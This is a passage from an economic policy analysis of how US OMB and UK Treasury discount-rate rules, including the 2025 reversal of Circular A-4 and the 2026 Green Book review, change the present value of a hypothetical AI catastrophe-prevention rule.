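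Blomquist's review, *Advice on Guidance*, recommends using weights only in supplementary estimates, because a single weighted total can hide whether a rule creates value or just moves it between groups. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* raises a more technical objection. OMB left the VSL unweighted on the assumption that people's willingness to pay for safety rises with income at exactly the rate the weights fall. If it rises more slowly, weighting each group's own VSL would place a higher value on protecting poorer people's lives than richer people's, which the article calls inequitable. The article also warns that weighting property losses could be very inefficient.

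Blomquist wanted the main estimate to cover only effects within the United States. He accepted that Americans might pay something to make an international agreement more likely, but thought the value of doing so would depend on uncertain negotiations and compliance. OMB's case for counting effects abroad was strongest for this kind of problem, where no country can protect its citizens alone. For AI, the disagreement is partly factual, because it depends on whether other governments would follow an American rule.

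Debate over the 2023 revision has continued since its reversal. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026), another of the reviewers, thought some changes worthwhile and others likely to obscure a rule's effects on welfare. Graham and Noe (2026) replied in March to an account of the Biden years by Richard Revesz, who had run the review office, and discussed how analysis of who gains and who loses should complement cost-benefit analysis. Kenkel, who also commented on the draft, sees an underlying choice, much older than the 2023 revision, between measuring economic efficiency and measuring social welfare more broadly.

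### Executive Order 14192

In January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, on deregulation, which directs OMB's director to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the version of September 17, 2003. The order criticizes the cost of regulation at length but gives no reason for changing the discount rate. The 2023 circular had applied to new proposed rules only since March 2024, and to most other final rules since the start of January 2025.

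| Guidance | Discount rate | Benefit of the example rule today | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 draft | 1.7% | $60.3 billion | +$40.3 billion |
| November 2023 | 2% | $55.2 billion | +$35.2 billion |
| November 2023, shadow price of 1.2 on the whole cost | 2% | $55.2 billion | +$31.2 billion |
| 2003 version, restored in 2025 | 3% | $41.2 billion | +$21.2 billion |
| 2003 version, restored in 2025 | 7% | $13.1 billion | −$6.9 billion |

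The reversal cut the benefit by a quarter at 3 percent and by three quarters at 7 percent. A rule that easily passed the cost-benefit test at 2 percent now passes at 3 percent and fails at 7 percent. The difference comes from the discount rate, not from new evidence about AI, since the cost, the probability and the number of deaths are the same in every row.

The order also made the discount rate less important. Whenever an agency proposes a new regulation, it has to identify at least ten existing ones for repeal, unless the law prevents this. The total added cost of all rules finalised in fiscal year 2025 had to be "significantly less than zero", with repeals counted as savings. Since then, OMB has been able to set each agency a yearly limit on added costs. These limits cover only costs, so the example rule counts as $20 billion against the limit whether its benefit is $13 billion or $55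 billion. Rules concerning a military, national security or foreign affairs function are exempt, which could include some AI rules, and the OMB director can exempt others.

In *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Shapiro similarly criticizes the order's predecessor from Trump's first term, which required agencies to remove two rules for each new one. He argues that it essentially discarded the cost-benefit framework earlier administrations had used for 36 years. Supporters of such limits can answer that agencies tend to overestimate the benefits of their own rules, and that a fixed budget forces them to remove old rules that no longer work.

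### Practice since the reversal

The 2003 version is in force in late 2026. The Environmental Protection Agency applied it in September 2025 to COBRA, its software for estimating the health benefits of cleaner air, telling users to use discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. The White House website's list of circulars still showed the revoked 2023 version in May 2026. There is no public sign that OMB is preparing another revision. The 2 percent rate was due for its first update in 2026, but the revocation removed the need for one.

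An analyst looking for a current official rate could also mistakenly use the discount rates that OMB (2026) published in March, which are for lease-purchase decisions and cost-effectiveness studies. OMB states that they do not apply to regulatory analysis.

It is less clear how much cost-benefit analysis agencies still do. In October 2025 OMB issued a memo to speed up its review of deregulatory actions, with a presumptive deadline of 28 days, according to the National Law Review. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group opposed to the administration's deregulation, had already predicted hasty reviews and careless analyses. *The Decline and Fall of the “Regulatory Czar”*, a critical commentary, accuses the administration of refusing to quantify the benefits of regulation at all. If so, the choice between 2, 3 and 7 percent makes no difference, because the agency has no benefit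 estimate to discount.

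## The 1 percent for catastrophe in the UK discount rate

OMB named the chance of a catastrophe as one reason to discount the distant future, but it never estimated that chance. From 2003 until October 2026, the British Treasury's 3.5 percent discount rate included a one-percentage-point allowance for catastrophic risk, written as L in its guidance. Anyone who used that rate to value AI safety was also using this allowance.

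### The four numbers behind 3.5 percent

The Treasury started from the Ramsey rule and added L:

r = δ + L + μg = 0.5 + 1.0 + (1 × 2.0) = 3.5 percent

Before 2003 the rate had been 6 percent for more than a decade. The example rule's benefit is worth $17.4 billion at 6 percent, which is less than the rule's cost, and $35.6 billion at 3.5 percent. The growth term, μg, accounts for most of the discounting at 3.5 percent and alone reduces the $100 billion benefit to $55.2 billion. Pure time preference reduces it further to $47.7 billion, and L takes off about another $12 billion.

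In the 2003 edition of *The Green Book*, the Treasury listed its evidence for each number. British income per person had grown by 2.1 percent a year from 1950 to 1998, and most of the studies it cited put μ close to 1. For δ it used an estimate of 0.5 by the economist M. F. G. Scott. Estimates in other studies ranged from 0 to 0.5, and the Treasury ruled out zero because that would mean pure time preference does not exist, which it found implausible. This reason doesn't address the view that impatience exists but a government should ignore it.

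Scott had also estimated δ and L together, from the long-run returns British savers had received. He arrived at 1.5 percent in 1977 and 1.3 percent in 1989, when he added American data. His work supports the total of 1.5 percent but doesn't show how to divide it between impatience and catastrophe.

### The lower rate for health and life

From 2018 the Treasury's rate for effects on health and life was 1.5 percent, which left out the growth term but kept δ and L. The example rule's whole benefit is lives saved, so this rate would have applied to it. At the illustrative $10 million per death, the benefit is worth $64.0 billion, $44.0 billion more than the cost.

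The lower rate of 1.5 percent should not be combined with a value of a statistical life that rises with incomes, because both adjust for the same growth. The Department for Transport has long raised its value for preventing a road death in line with GDP per head. If that value rises by 2 percent a year, also using the 1.5 percent rate gives an overstated benefit of $115.9 billion for the example rule.

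Whether L belongs in the health rate depends on what it means. If L is the chance that nobody will be left, it applies to lives as much as to money. If it is a premium for benefits that rise and fall with the economy, it does not belong in the health rate. Freeman and Groom find it inconsistent that the Treasury put a risk premium designed for consumption into a rate for wellbeing. If L is ordinary mortality, a good estimate of the life-years a policy saves already allows for the chance that people die of something else, so using L as well counts those deaths twice. Without L, the health rate would be 0.5 percent and the example rule's benefit would be $86.1 billion.

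### How the meaning of L changed

In 2003 the Treasury called L "catastrophe risk" and defined it as the likelihood of an event so devastating that it wipes out all the returns from a policy, or at least changes them radically and unpredictably. Its examples were major wars, natural disasters and new technology that makes a project obsolete, and most such events would leave many people alive.

Five years later the Treasury explained why its figure was ten times the 0.1 percent a year that the Stern Review had allowed for human extinction. Lowe (2008), in *Intergenerational wealth transfers and social discounting*, a supplement to the official guidance, wrote that L covers much more than extinction. It also allows for unforeseen changes in political priorities, the economy, society and technology. These changes matter to an ordinary public project but were largely irrelevant to Stern's study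 of climate change.

The 2018 edition described L as an allowance for unpredictable risks that analysts do not normally include in an appraisal. It kept obsolescence and natural disasters as examples, and added a small premium for systematic risk because the benefits of most projects rise and fall with national income. In *Social Discount Rates for Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a report for the Treasury, Freeman, Groom and Spackman (2018) called this mixture a "practical short-cut" and explained that part of L makes up for risks that project analysts overlook. For example, few people appraising a German nuclear power station would have considered that a tsunami in Japan might lead to its early closure.

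In February 2026 HM Treasury dropped obsolescence from the examples but kept natural disasters and the premium. It described the 1 percent as "the probability of catastrophic risk", although a risk premium is not a probability. The figure had not changed in 23 years. In June, Freeman and Groom recommended treating the extra percentage point purely as an adjustment for systematic risk.

The Treasury had used the discount rate as a catch-all before. In 1980 it estimated the right rate at 5 percent, but departments normally used 7 percent because analysts tended to overestimate benefits and underestimate costs. The Treasury removed the extra two points in 1982, and analysts now correct for optimism in the costs and benefits themselves. Freeman and Groom would likewise account for obsolescence in the benefits, by assigning it a probability and lowering the expected benefit.

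Rough estimates suggest that systematic risk and extinction together explain at most about a third of the 1 percent. Freeman and Groom consider a project expected to yield £100 million in ten years, with a 95 percent chance of a result between £50 million and £150 million. Using the Treasury's own μ, they calculate that its premium for systematic risk can't exceed 0.22 percentage points. Stern's allowance for extinction adds 0.1. The rest of L would have to come mainly from obsolescence and overlooked project risks, which vary a lot between projects. A rule written for today's AI models could be out of date long before a flood wall is, but a flat allowance treats the two alike.

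### Where the number came from

The 2003 guidance cites four estimates of L in a footnote: 1.0 from David Newbery in 1992, 1.2 from Erhun Kula in 1987, 1.2 from David Pearce and David Ulph in 1995, and 1.1 from the consultancy OXERA in 2002, falling to 1 in the near future. According to Freeman and Groom, three of the four are based on the rate at which individuals die.

Kula reasoned that people discount their future wellbeing by the chance of not being alive to enjoy it, so he used the average yearly death rate, which was 1.18 percent in 1975. OXERA's *A Social Time Preference Rate for Use in Long-Term Discounting* (2002) also used death rates. Deaths in Britain were 1.11 percent of the population in 1991 and 1.02 percent in 2000, and official projections put them at 1.00 percent for 2021.

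Only Newbery's estimate concerned catastrophe in the usual sense. He wrote his paper for the Forestry Commission, which has to plan far ahead because trees grow slowly, and his 1 percent reflected the perceived risk of the end of mankind within 100 years. Pearce and Ulph noticed that dividing British deaths by the population gave a similar number, and OXERA made the same comparison. The similarity is a coincidence. About 1 percent of the population dies in an ordinary year, but births and immigration replace them, whereas nobody would replace the dead if humanity ended.

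Freeman and Groom test the death-rate approach with two imaginary societies that have the same constant population and standard of living. Everybody dies at 65 in the first and at 70 in the second, and a newborn replaces each person who dies. Wellbeing is the same in both societies every year, but the yearly death rate is about 1.54 percent in the first and 1.43 percent in the second, so a discount rate that includes it would value the future less in the first. The societies differ only in how soon the benefits go to people who are not alive today.

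Someone could defend that result on the grounds that a government answers to the citizens who vote and pay tax now, and fewer of them will be alive to benefit from a project that takes 50 years. But counting a benefit for less because it will go to somebody else is a value choice. Freeman and Groom reject it because the Treasury's calculation otherwise ignores who receives a benefit. The Treasury cited Pearce and Ulph in support of L, but they too questioned whether a person's rising risk of death should affect how a government weighs different years.

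### Taking 1 percent literally

If the 1 percent for catastrophe is the yearly chance that humanity ends, humanity has a 74 percent chance of surviving the next 30 years and a 37 percent chance of surviving the next century. At Stern's 0.1 percent, the chance of surviving a century is about 90 percent. Freeman and Groom describe figures like these as substantive beliefs about extinction, and think that 1 percent overstates the risk of complete collapse.

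Other estimates fall in between. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2003 that the odds of our civilisation reaching the end of the century without a serious setback were no better than even. Freeman and Groom convert even odds over 100 years to a yearly risk of about 0.7 percent. But humanity could survive a serious setback, so the yearly risk of extinction on Rees's view should be lower. An analyst who thinks AI has an even chance of ending humanity within a century would also arrive at 0.7 percent a year.

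Stern's figure isn't precise either. Lowe describes 0.1 percent as the lowest value possible at one decimal place, and notes that the Review considered it generous. One respondent to Freeman and Groom's 2026 survey said it looked "pulled out of thin air". The 68 people who suggested values for the Treasury's formula gave a median of 0.7 percent for L, and the nine invited experts among them gave 1 percent. The survey doesn't settle how likely extinction is, because its questions were about L as a risk premium.

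The Treasury's own long-run rates do not fit a constant 1 percent annual risk of extinction. In the schedule Lowe published, the standard rate fell to 1 percent after 300 years, and the version without pure time preference fell to 0.86 percent. With that risk, rates this low would be possible only if people expected to become poorer. The Treasury reached these figures by scaling down the whole rate, including L, to reflect uncertainty.

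| What the rate contains | Discount rate | Benefit of the example rule today | Benefit minus $20 billion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK rate before 2003 | 6% | $17.4 billion | −$2.6 billion |
| UK standard rate, 2003–2026 | 3.5% | $35.6 billion | +$15.6 billion |
| Standard rate, with Stern's 0.1 for L | 2.6% | $46.3 billion | +$26.3 billion |
| Standard rate without L | 2.5% | $47.7 billion | +$27.7 billion |
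| UK rate for health and life | 1.5% | $64.0 billion | +$44.0 billion |
| Health rate, with Stern's 0.1 for L | 0.6% | $83.6 billion | +$63.6 billion |
| Health rate without L | 0.5% | $86.1 billion | +$66.1 billion |

L removes about a quarter of the example rule's benefit at either rate, but it does not change whether the rule passes. Over 100 years at a constant rate, it would remove more than 60 percent, so it matters much more in an analysis that counts the lives of later generations.

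### Counting the same risk twice

People who study AI catastrophe often estimate its probability year by year. An analyst who does this and then discounts at the official rate may count the same risk twice.

Suppose the analyst puts the chance that AI will end humanity at 0.5 percent each year. The chance that humanity survives to year 30 is then 86 percent, and the analyst multiplies the example rule's benefit by that. Discounting the result at 2.5 percent, which excludes L, gives $41.0 billion. Discounting it at the standard 3.5 percent gives $30.7 billion, because L reduces the value by a further quarter.

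Under the 2018 and 2026 definitions, L covers only risks that analysts do not normally include in an appraisal. This analyst has already included the risk from AI, so the second deduction seems wrong if L also includes it. But the guidance does not break down the 1 percent, so the analyst cannot tell how much to remove.

Both deductions would be legitimate if L excluded AI, and AI is unlikely to have played a part in any of the four estimates, which date from 1987 to 2002. But nuclear war, asteroids and every other non-AI risk of extinction would then have to add up to 1 percent a year, ten times Stern's figure. It seems more reasonable to leave L out, model the chance of extinction from AI directly, and add a small separate allowance for extinction from other causes.

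### How a fixed L hides the benefit of safety

The opposite mistake is to rely on L alone. The analyst looks up the discount rate, so it does not change with the policy. If the risk of extinction appears only in the rate, a policy's reduction of that risk has no effect on the result.

If yearly wellbeing stays constant for as long as humanity survives, its value today, discounted continuously, is the yearly amount divided by δ + L. With δ at 0.5 percent and L at 1.0 percent, this comes to 66.7 years' worth of wellbeing. If a policy permanently cuts the yearly risk of extinction to 0.9 percent, the value rises to 71.4 years' worth, a gain of 7 percent. An analyst who keeps L at the official 1.0 percent will find no gain.

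The gain depends heavily on how long the policy lasts. If the risk goes back to 1.0 percent after 30 years, the gain is only about 2.4 percent. It also depends on δ. With no pure time preference, permanently cutting the risk by a tenth raises the value by 11 percent, whether the starting risk is 1 percent or 0.1 percent. Two analysts who agree about the danger of AI could therefore disagree about how much to spend on reducing it.

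The example rule partly avoids this problem because its benefit includes the deaths it averts. But an analyst could still go wrong by raising L because of fear of AI. Raising L from 1 to 2 percent gives a standard rate of 4.5 percent and reduces the benefit from $35.6 billion to $26.7 billion. The more dangerous the analyst thinks AI is, the less the safety rule seems to be worth. This makes sense if the danger comes from something the rule cannot affect, since humanity might end before the rule does any good, but not if the rule is supposed to reduce the extra danger.

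Freeman and Groom accept that a risk of extinction can go into the discount rate when it is small, constant and unaffected by policy. They cite the economist Partha Dasgupta, who observed that this shortcut replaces an uncertain future with a certain one that has smaller numbers. When policy changes the risk, or the risk changes over time, Freeman and Groom want analysts to model it directly. For an AI rule, analysts would estimate the chance that humanity survives to each future year with and without the rule, and discount both cases at a rate that excludes L.

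Estimating a project's effect on catastrophe risk separately is harder than using the official figure, and most public projects don't need it. A new road has no noticeable effect on the chance of extinction, so the official figure leaves out nothing important, and a flat percentage point for risks the analyst missed is easy to apply. In 2018, Freeman and colleagues defended the full 3.5 percent rate on practical grounds, as a consensus value in the middle of a range from 1 to 4.5 percent.

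### Why a disaster that people survive lowers the rate

L always raises the discount rate. This is right for extinction, because there is no point in saving for people who will not exist. It is wrong for a disaster that leaves survivors poorer than people are now, because an extra pound will be worth more to them than to us.

Suppose a disaster has a 10 percent chance of happening before year 30, and a project will certainly deliver £1 in that year to anyone who is alive. If the disaster is extinction, the £1 has a 90 percent chance of reaching somebody, so it is worth 0.9 times as much as it would be without the risk. If the disaster instead halves everybody's consumption, the £1 always reaches somebody and, with μ at 1, is worth twice as much after the disaster. On average it is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2, or 1.1 times as much as it would be without the risk. The risk of extinction adds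 about 0.35 percentage points to the yearly discount rate, and the risk of impoverishment subtracts about 0.32.

A more severe disaster widens the gap. If consumption falls by 90 percent instead of half, the £1 is worth 1.9 times as much, and the rate drops by more than two points. The benefit is extremely valuable as long as a few very poor people survive to receive it, but its value drops abruptly to zero at extinction.

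Freeman and Groom think most catastrophes relevant to government appraisal are ones people survive. They estimate that allowing for such disasters should lower the basic rate by about half a percentage point, whereas the Treasury's L raised it by a full point. Their figure applies to benefits that arrive whatever happens. Many projects do worst in a disaster, as when a toll road loses its traffic in a depression, and an additional risk premium raises the rate again for those projects.

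An AI catastrophe could cause extinction or leave most people alive. The one in the example kills 10 million people, roughly one in 800 of the world's population. Almost everybody would survive it, so it gives no reason to add an extinction term to the discount rate, and if it also wrecked the economy, it would be a reason to lower the rate. An analyst worried mainly about extinction should raise the rate instead. Analysts who combine both possibilities as catastrophic risk, as the Treasury did, cannot tell from the total whether they have made the rate too high or too low.

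## The UK reform of 2026

In June 2026 Freeman and Groom proposed replacing the Treasury's mixed allowance for catastrophe with a clearer, separate term for disasters. They built the British discount rate from a risk-free rate of 2 percent and a 1 percent premium for systematic risk. The Treasury cut its headline rate from 3.5 to 3 percent that autumn, which raises the present value of the example rule's benefit from $35.6 billion to $41.2 billion.

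The review grew out of complaints that *The Green Book* was bad at assessing "transformational change", meaning projects big enough to alter the course of a region or the whole economy.

### How the new rate adds up

The risk-free rate is the discount rate for a benefit that is certain to arrive. Freeman and Groom start from the Ramsey rule and add a new term, R, for rare disasters:

r = δ + μg + R = 0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.875 percent

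They leave pure time preference, δ, at 0.5 percent. They cut expected growth, g, from 2 to 1.5 percent and raise the elasticity of marginal utility, μ, from 1 to 1.25. They would use the same 1.25 to weigh gains to rich and poor people alive today, which would end the mismatch in the Treasury's guidance. The changes to g and μ almost cancel out, because μg falls only from 2 to 1.875 percent.

Nearly all of the cut comes from removing R, the 1 percent premium. The sum is 2.375 percent without R, and adding it back gives 3.375 percent, close to the old rate.

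Freeman and Groom check the 1.875 percent figure against other evidence, including the real yields on British government bonds, and settle on 2 percent. In June, those yields ranged from 1.7 percent at 10 years to 2.2 percent at 20 and 30 years.

The discount rate still falls over time. For standard projects it is 3 percent a year for the first 30 years, 2.5 percent from year 31 to year 75, and 2.25 percent from year 76 to year 125. The old schedule relied on historical American interest rates. Freeman and Groom used British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary fluctuations in growth barely lower the long-run rate. Only uncertainty about whether growth will settle at a persistently lower level reduces it substantially, and the resulting schedule is flatter than the old one. A benefit of $100 billion in 100 years is worth $7.8 billion today on the new schedule, compared with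 $5.2 billion at a constant 3 percent.

### The rare-disaster term

R is negative because a pound is worth more to the impoverished survivors of a disaster. People who fear hard times save more as a precaution, and with a negative R the government does the same.

Freeman and Groom consider any value from −1 to 0 plausible. Across that range, the example rule's benefit at the Ramsey rate varies from $66.4 billion to $49.5 billion, before any risk premium.

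In a simple version of the model with μ at 1.25, a one-in-275 chance each year of a disaster that permanently halves everybody's consumption gives an R of −0.5, which lowers the discount rate by half a percentage point. A pound is worth 2.4 times as much after such a disaster. A one-in-3,400 yearly chance of losing 90 percent of consumption has about the same effect, because a pound would then be worth almost 18 times as much. The size of R therefore depends heavily on disasters far worse than anything in Britain's economic records.

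An analyst who thought AI added a one-in-3,400 yearly chance of that kind of impoverishment to the risks already in R would have reason to double the term. The lower rate would then apply to roads and hospitals as well as to AI rules.

### L as a premium for systematic risk

Freeman and Groom keep L at 1 percent but give it "a very different conceptual justification", treating it only as the risk premium for an average public project.

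An old argument from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind holds that governments need no such premium because they spread each project's risk over so many people that they can ignore it. Freeman and Groom find this difficult to support on the latest evidence. Spreading risk helps if a project might fail for reasons specific to it, but not if the project does badly just when everybody is poorer.

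Freeman and Groom estimated the premium in two ways. The standard welfare model gives a figure close to zero. Adding rare disasters to the model raises the estimate to between 0.3 and 0.5 percent, and they consider 0.5 percent defensible.

The other method uses financial markets. British shares are expected to earn about 5 to 5.5 percentage points a year more than safe bonds. Freeman and Groom reduce this to between 4 and 4.5 points, partly because investors need extra returns to cover tax and trading costs that a government does not face. They multiply the result by beta, which here measures how strongly an investment's returns move with the stock market, and use a beta of 0.4 to 0.5 for public projects. As one check, they looked at two listed trusts that mostly own schools, hospitals and public offices, whose shares had betas of 0.50 to 0.55. The central estimate is 0.45 × 4.25, or 1.9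 percent.

The recommended 1 percent premium is a judgement between 0.5 and 1.9, informed by other governments' practice. The choice of premium matters more than the details of the Ramsey rule. With a risk-free rate of 2 percent, the example rule's benefit is $47.7 billion with the lower premium and $31.7 billion with the higher one.

The new definition of L removes most of the double counting that the old one made likely. An analyst who puts the yearly chance of extinction from AI at 0.5 percent can now account for that risk separately and then discount at the full 3 percent, which gives $35.4 billion for the example rule.

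The drawback is that an analyst who forgets to model extinction now makes no allowance for it. If the risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year, as the Stern Review assumed, this error overstates a benefit 30 years away by only about 3 percent. At the much higher probabilities that some people assign to extinction from AI, the error would be serious.

### The rate for social insurance

Freeman and Groom would normally apply the same 1 percent premium to every project. One exception is for what they call social insurance, meaning public measures against severe risks to the whole of society. These measures bring the most benefit when the economy is doing worst. For example, a stockpile of protective equipment is of little use in a normal year but extremely valuable in a pandemic.

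For these projects they recommend a premium of −0.5 percent, which makes the discount rate 1.5 percent for the first 30 years, 1 percent up to year 75, and 0.75 percent up to year 125. At these rates the example rule's benefit is $64.0 billion. A benefit of $100 billion that arrives in 100 years is worth $33.9 billion today, more than four times as much as on the standard schedule.

Cutting the discount rate from 2 to 1.5 percent is a modest adjustment for a project that is purely insurance. Suppose again that a disaster has a 10 percent chance of halving consumption before year 30. One project pays £1 in year 30 whatever happens, and another pays £10 only if the disaster has happened. Both pay £1 on average, but with μ at 1.25 the second is worth about twice as much. The lower rate raises the value of a benefit in year 30 by only 16 percent. Real projects usually do some good in normal times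 too, which is a reason for a smaller adjustment.

Freeman and Groom's examples are pandemic preparedness, counter-terrorism against the largest attacks, and protection in wartime. In *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), a professional body consulted on the review, adds flood defences, climate adaptation and the resilience of critical infrastructure.

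### Would AI safety qualify?

The review's 15-page summary does not mention AI. Under the review's recommendations, the standard rate applies until the Treasury agrees to an exception, so a department would have to persuade the Treasury to allow the lower rate for an AI safety rule.

The best argument for an exception is that a rule to prevent an AI catastrophe resembles counter-terrorism. Both do good by stopping a disaster, and Freeman and Groom accept that prevention can count as social insurance. The rule fits their definition well if the catastrophe would also cause an economic collapse, as a failure of power and payment systems might.

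The argument is weaker if AI makes people much richer before it becomes dangerous. Systems capable of killing millions of people might also be able to speed up economic growth. The danger would then be greatest when consumption was unusually high and an extra pound was worth less than usual, so a higher discount rate would be appropriate for a rule whose benefits came in those years. Whether AI risk is greater when people are poorer or richer is a factual question, but there is no past record to help answer it.

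Another difficulty is that the example rule's main benefit is saving lives, and the monetary value of a life does not rise in a disaster. The VSL depends on what people can afford to pay for safety. If a disaster halves their consumption and they will then pay half as much, the VSL halves. Each pound is worth 2.4 times as much, so the two effects together raise the value of saving a life by only about 19 percent. If willingness to pay falls faster than income, the value may not rise at all. The case for the 1.5 percent rate is therefore stronger for the economic damage that an AI rule prevents than for the deaths.

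The argument for a low discount rate does not apply to human extinction either. It relies on the value of an extra pound to poor survivors, and extinction leaves no survivors. A rule that prevents extinction may be worth far more than one that prevents a depression, but only because of the number of lives and years at stake, which should be counted in the benefits and not in the discount rate.

### Irreversible and transformational effects

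Freeman and Groom write that irreversible outcomes, "such as extinction or lock-in", are better handled with real options analysis than by relying on a discount rate. The passage is about the natural environment, so they presumably mean the extinction of species, but the reasoning also applies to humans.

Suppose the example rule is equally likely to lower the chance of catastrophe by two in a thousand or to do nothing, and that researchers will know which in ten years. At a 3 percent discount rate, acting today is worth $21.2 billion after costs. Waiting is worth $33.8 billion, because the government then pays only if the rule works. But this assumes the rule would work just as well if it started late. If a ten-year delay would reduce its effect by more than about 30 percent, acting now is better. Delay could weaken the rule if developers had by then released systems that nobody can recall,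 and an analyst would have to estimate how likely that is.

Transformational projects raise a different problem because they can change the growth rate assumed in the discount rate. For these, Freeman and Groom recommend explicit welfare analysis, which compares people's wellbeing with and without the project. With μ at 1.25, losing half of one's consumption is about 1.5 times as bad as the money lost would suggest, and losing 90 percent is about 3.5 times as bad, a difference that an ordinary present value leaves out.

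If the Treasury still prefers to use a discount rate for transformational projects, Freeman and Groom would keep the usual risk-free rate and allow a different risk premium where there is evidence for one. Their summary gives no threshold for calling a project transformational. A large AI catastrophe would alter the economy more than any railway, so a rule designed to prevent one seems a strong candidate for that category, even if the rule costs little.

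They also want explicit welfare analysis for anything more than 125 years away, such as the later stages of cleaning up nuclear sites. Using a rate of 2.5 percent when the correct rate is 3 percent raises the value of a benefit 30 years away by 16 percent, but multiplies the value of a benefit 200 years away by about 2.6. Much of the philosophical case for preventing extinction rests on people who would live more than 125 years from now, and the new schedule gives no rate for them. Instead of the old second calculation with δ at zero, analysts would show the undiscounted benefits year by year, so that ministers could consider fairness between generations separately.

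The IFoA welcomes the move towards broader analysis but warns that practical and consistent methods are still hard to develop. Officials working to a deadline may find a single discount rate much easier to use.

### What the Treasury adopted

The Treasury said on 4 September it would lower the discount rate as part of its plans to boost investment, Reuters reported in *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026). On 28 October it updated *The Green Book* and published a 19-page formal response to the discount rate review, according to EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026).

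The University of York reports that ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part, which leaves three they did not accept. The Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the 3 percent headline rate in the Budget, and the government promised to review the rate every five years.

The university's announcement mentions other changes to the discount rate but does not specify whether they include the social-insurance rate, the end of the separate health rate or the new meaning of L. The 3 percent headline rate does not show whether the meaning of L changed, because the Treasury could have reached it either through Freeman and Groom's 2 plus 1 or by lowering the growth term and keeping the old L. Anyone valuing an AI rule for a British department should check all three points in the revised guidance before departing from 3 percent.

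The health rate matters most for the example rule. Freeman and Groom would replace the health rate with a VSL that rises by about 2 percent a year. At the new 3 percent rate, that gives a benefit of $74.6 billion, compared with $64.0 billion at the health rate. If the value of health rose by only 1.5 percent a year, in line with their new growth figure, the benefit would be $64.4 billion. They want more research on how fast willingness to pay for health rises with income.

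The old health rate and the proposed social-insurance rate are easy to confuse because both are 1.5 percent. Using the health rate with a rising VSL counts growth twice, but using the social-insurance rate does not, because that rate is low for a different reason. Both calculations give $115.9 billion, but that estimate is defensible only with the social-insurance rate, and only if the rule qualifies as social insurance.

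| Basis | Discount rate | Benefit of the example rule today | Benefit minus $20 billion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline rate until October 2026 | 3.5% | $35.6 billion | +$15.6 billion |
| Headline rate since October 2026 | 3% | $41.2 billion | +$21.2 billion |
| Old health rate, or proposed social-insurance rate | 1.5% | $64.0 billion | +$44.0 billion |
| Headline rate, VSL rising 2% a year | 3% | $74.6 billion | +$54.6 billion |
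| Proposed social-insurance rate, VSL rising 2% a year | 1.5% | $115.9 billion | +$95.9 billion |

The example rule passes on every line. If it cost $50 billion, it would fail at a 3 percent discount rate with a fixed VSL, but it would pass if the rate were 1.5 percent or the VSL rose by 2 percent a year.

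## Growth assumptions when AI may change growth

Official discount rates are based on the assumption that the economy will keep growing at roughly its past pace. That is reasonable for evaluating a road but less so for AI policy, because many people who fear an AI catastrophe also expect AI to make the world much richer first. Under the Ramsey rule, faster growth means a higher discount rate, so an analyst who uses the official rate for AI policy is also assuming that AI will not change growth much.

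### The growth rate inside official discount rates

British guidance states its growth assumption. The old 3.5 percent discount rate used a g of 2 percent, the average yearly growth of real consumption per person between 1949 and 1999. Freeman and Groom call that figure out of date. HM Treasury's February guidance listed other estimates: 2.2 percent for 1949 to 2016, 1.7 percent for 1996 to 2016, and 1.9 percent implied by a 2017 official forecast. Freeman and Groom's 1.5 percent is close to average growth over the last 50 years, and they consider anything from 1 to 1.75 percent plausible. With their μ of 1.25, moving from one end of that range to the other changes the discount rate by less than one percentage point.

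US guidance has no explicit g, but the Treasury yields behind OMB's 3 percent rate partly reflect how much growth investors expect. People who expect to be richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more interest. With δ at 0.5 percent and μ at 1, the 3 percent rate corresponds to growth of 2.5 percent a year, and the 2023 rate of 2 percent to growth of 1.5 percent. These conversions are rough because yields also respond to government borrowing and demand for safe assets. The yields behind the 3 percent rate also date from before 2003, when investors had little reason to think about an AI boom.

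### What official forecasters expect from AI

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) makes the UK's official economic forecasts. Its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, assumes that AI will add only 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth by the medium term. Even with this addition, underlying productivity growth reaches only 1.1 percent in 2031. The OBR calls the scale and timing of the AI effect highly uncertain.

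The evidence so far that AI is raising growth is mixed. In September 2026, 30 percent of British businesses reported using some form of AI, twice the share two years earlier. Output per worker in the information and communication sector has grown by 7.6 percent a year since late 2024, compared with 5.6 percent before the pandemic. But growth has also picked up in hotels and restaurants, where AI is unlikely to be the reason.

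The OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) assumes that GDP per person will grow by about 1.5 percent a year over the next 50 years, including a growing effect from AI. An analyst who uses Freeman and Groom's g of 1.5 percent is therefore already close to the OBR's assumption and should not add another 0.2 points for AI. A real AI boom would be unusual by historical standards. According to the same report, British output per hour grew by 3.8 percent a year between 1946 and 1973, the fastest period since 1760.

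The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes projections for Congress, is about as cautious. CBO (2026) expects wider use of generative AI to speed up productivity growth while an ageing population holds back the supply of workers. Slides from CBO (2026) project average GDP growth of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, from the conservative think tank AEI, says that AI accounts for 0.1 percentage points of that and that the Trump administration expects total growth of 3.0 percent. *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, also puts the AI effect in CBO's projection at 0.1 points.

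These are sensible readings of the data on what AI has done so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that AI's effects on total US productivity still look small, and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. It also notes that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. That leaves open what happens once firms use it heavily or much more capable systems arrive, which is the period that people worried about AI catastrophe mostly have in mind.

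### Combining an AI boom with an ordinary rate

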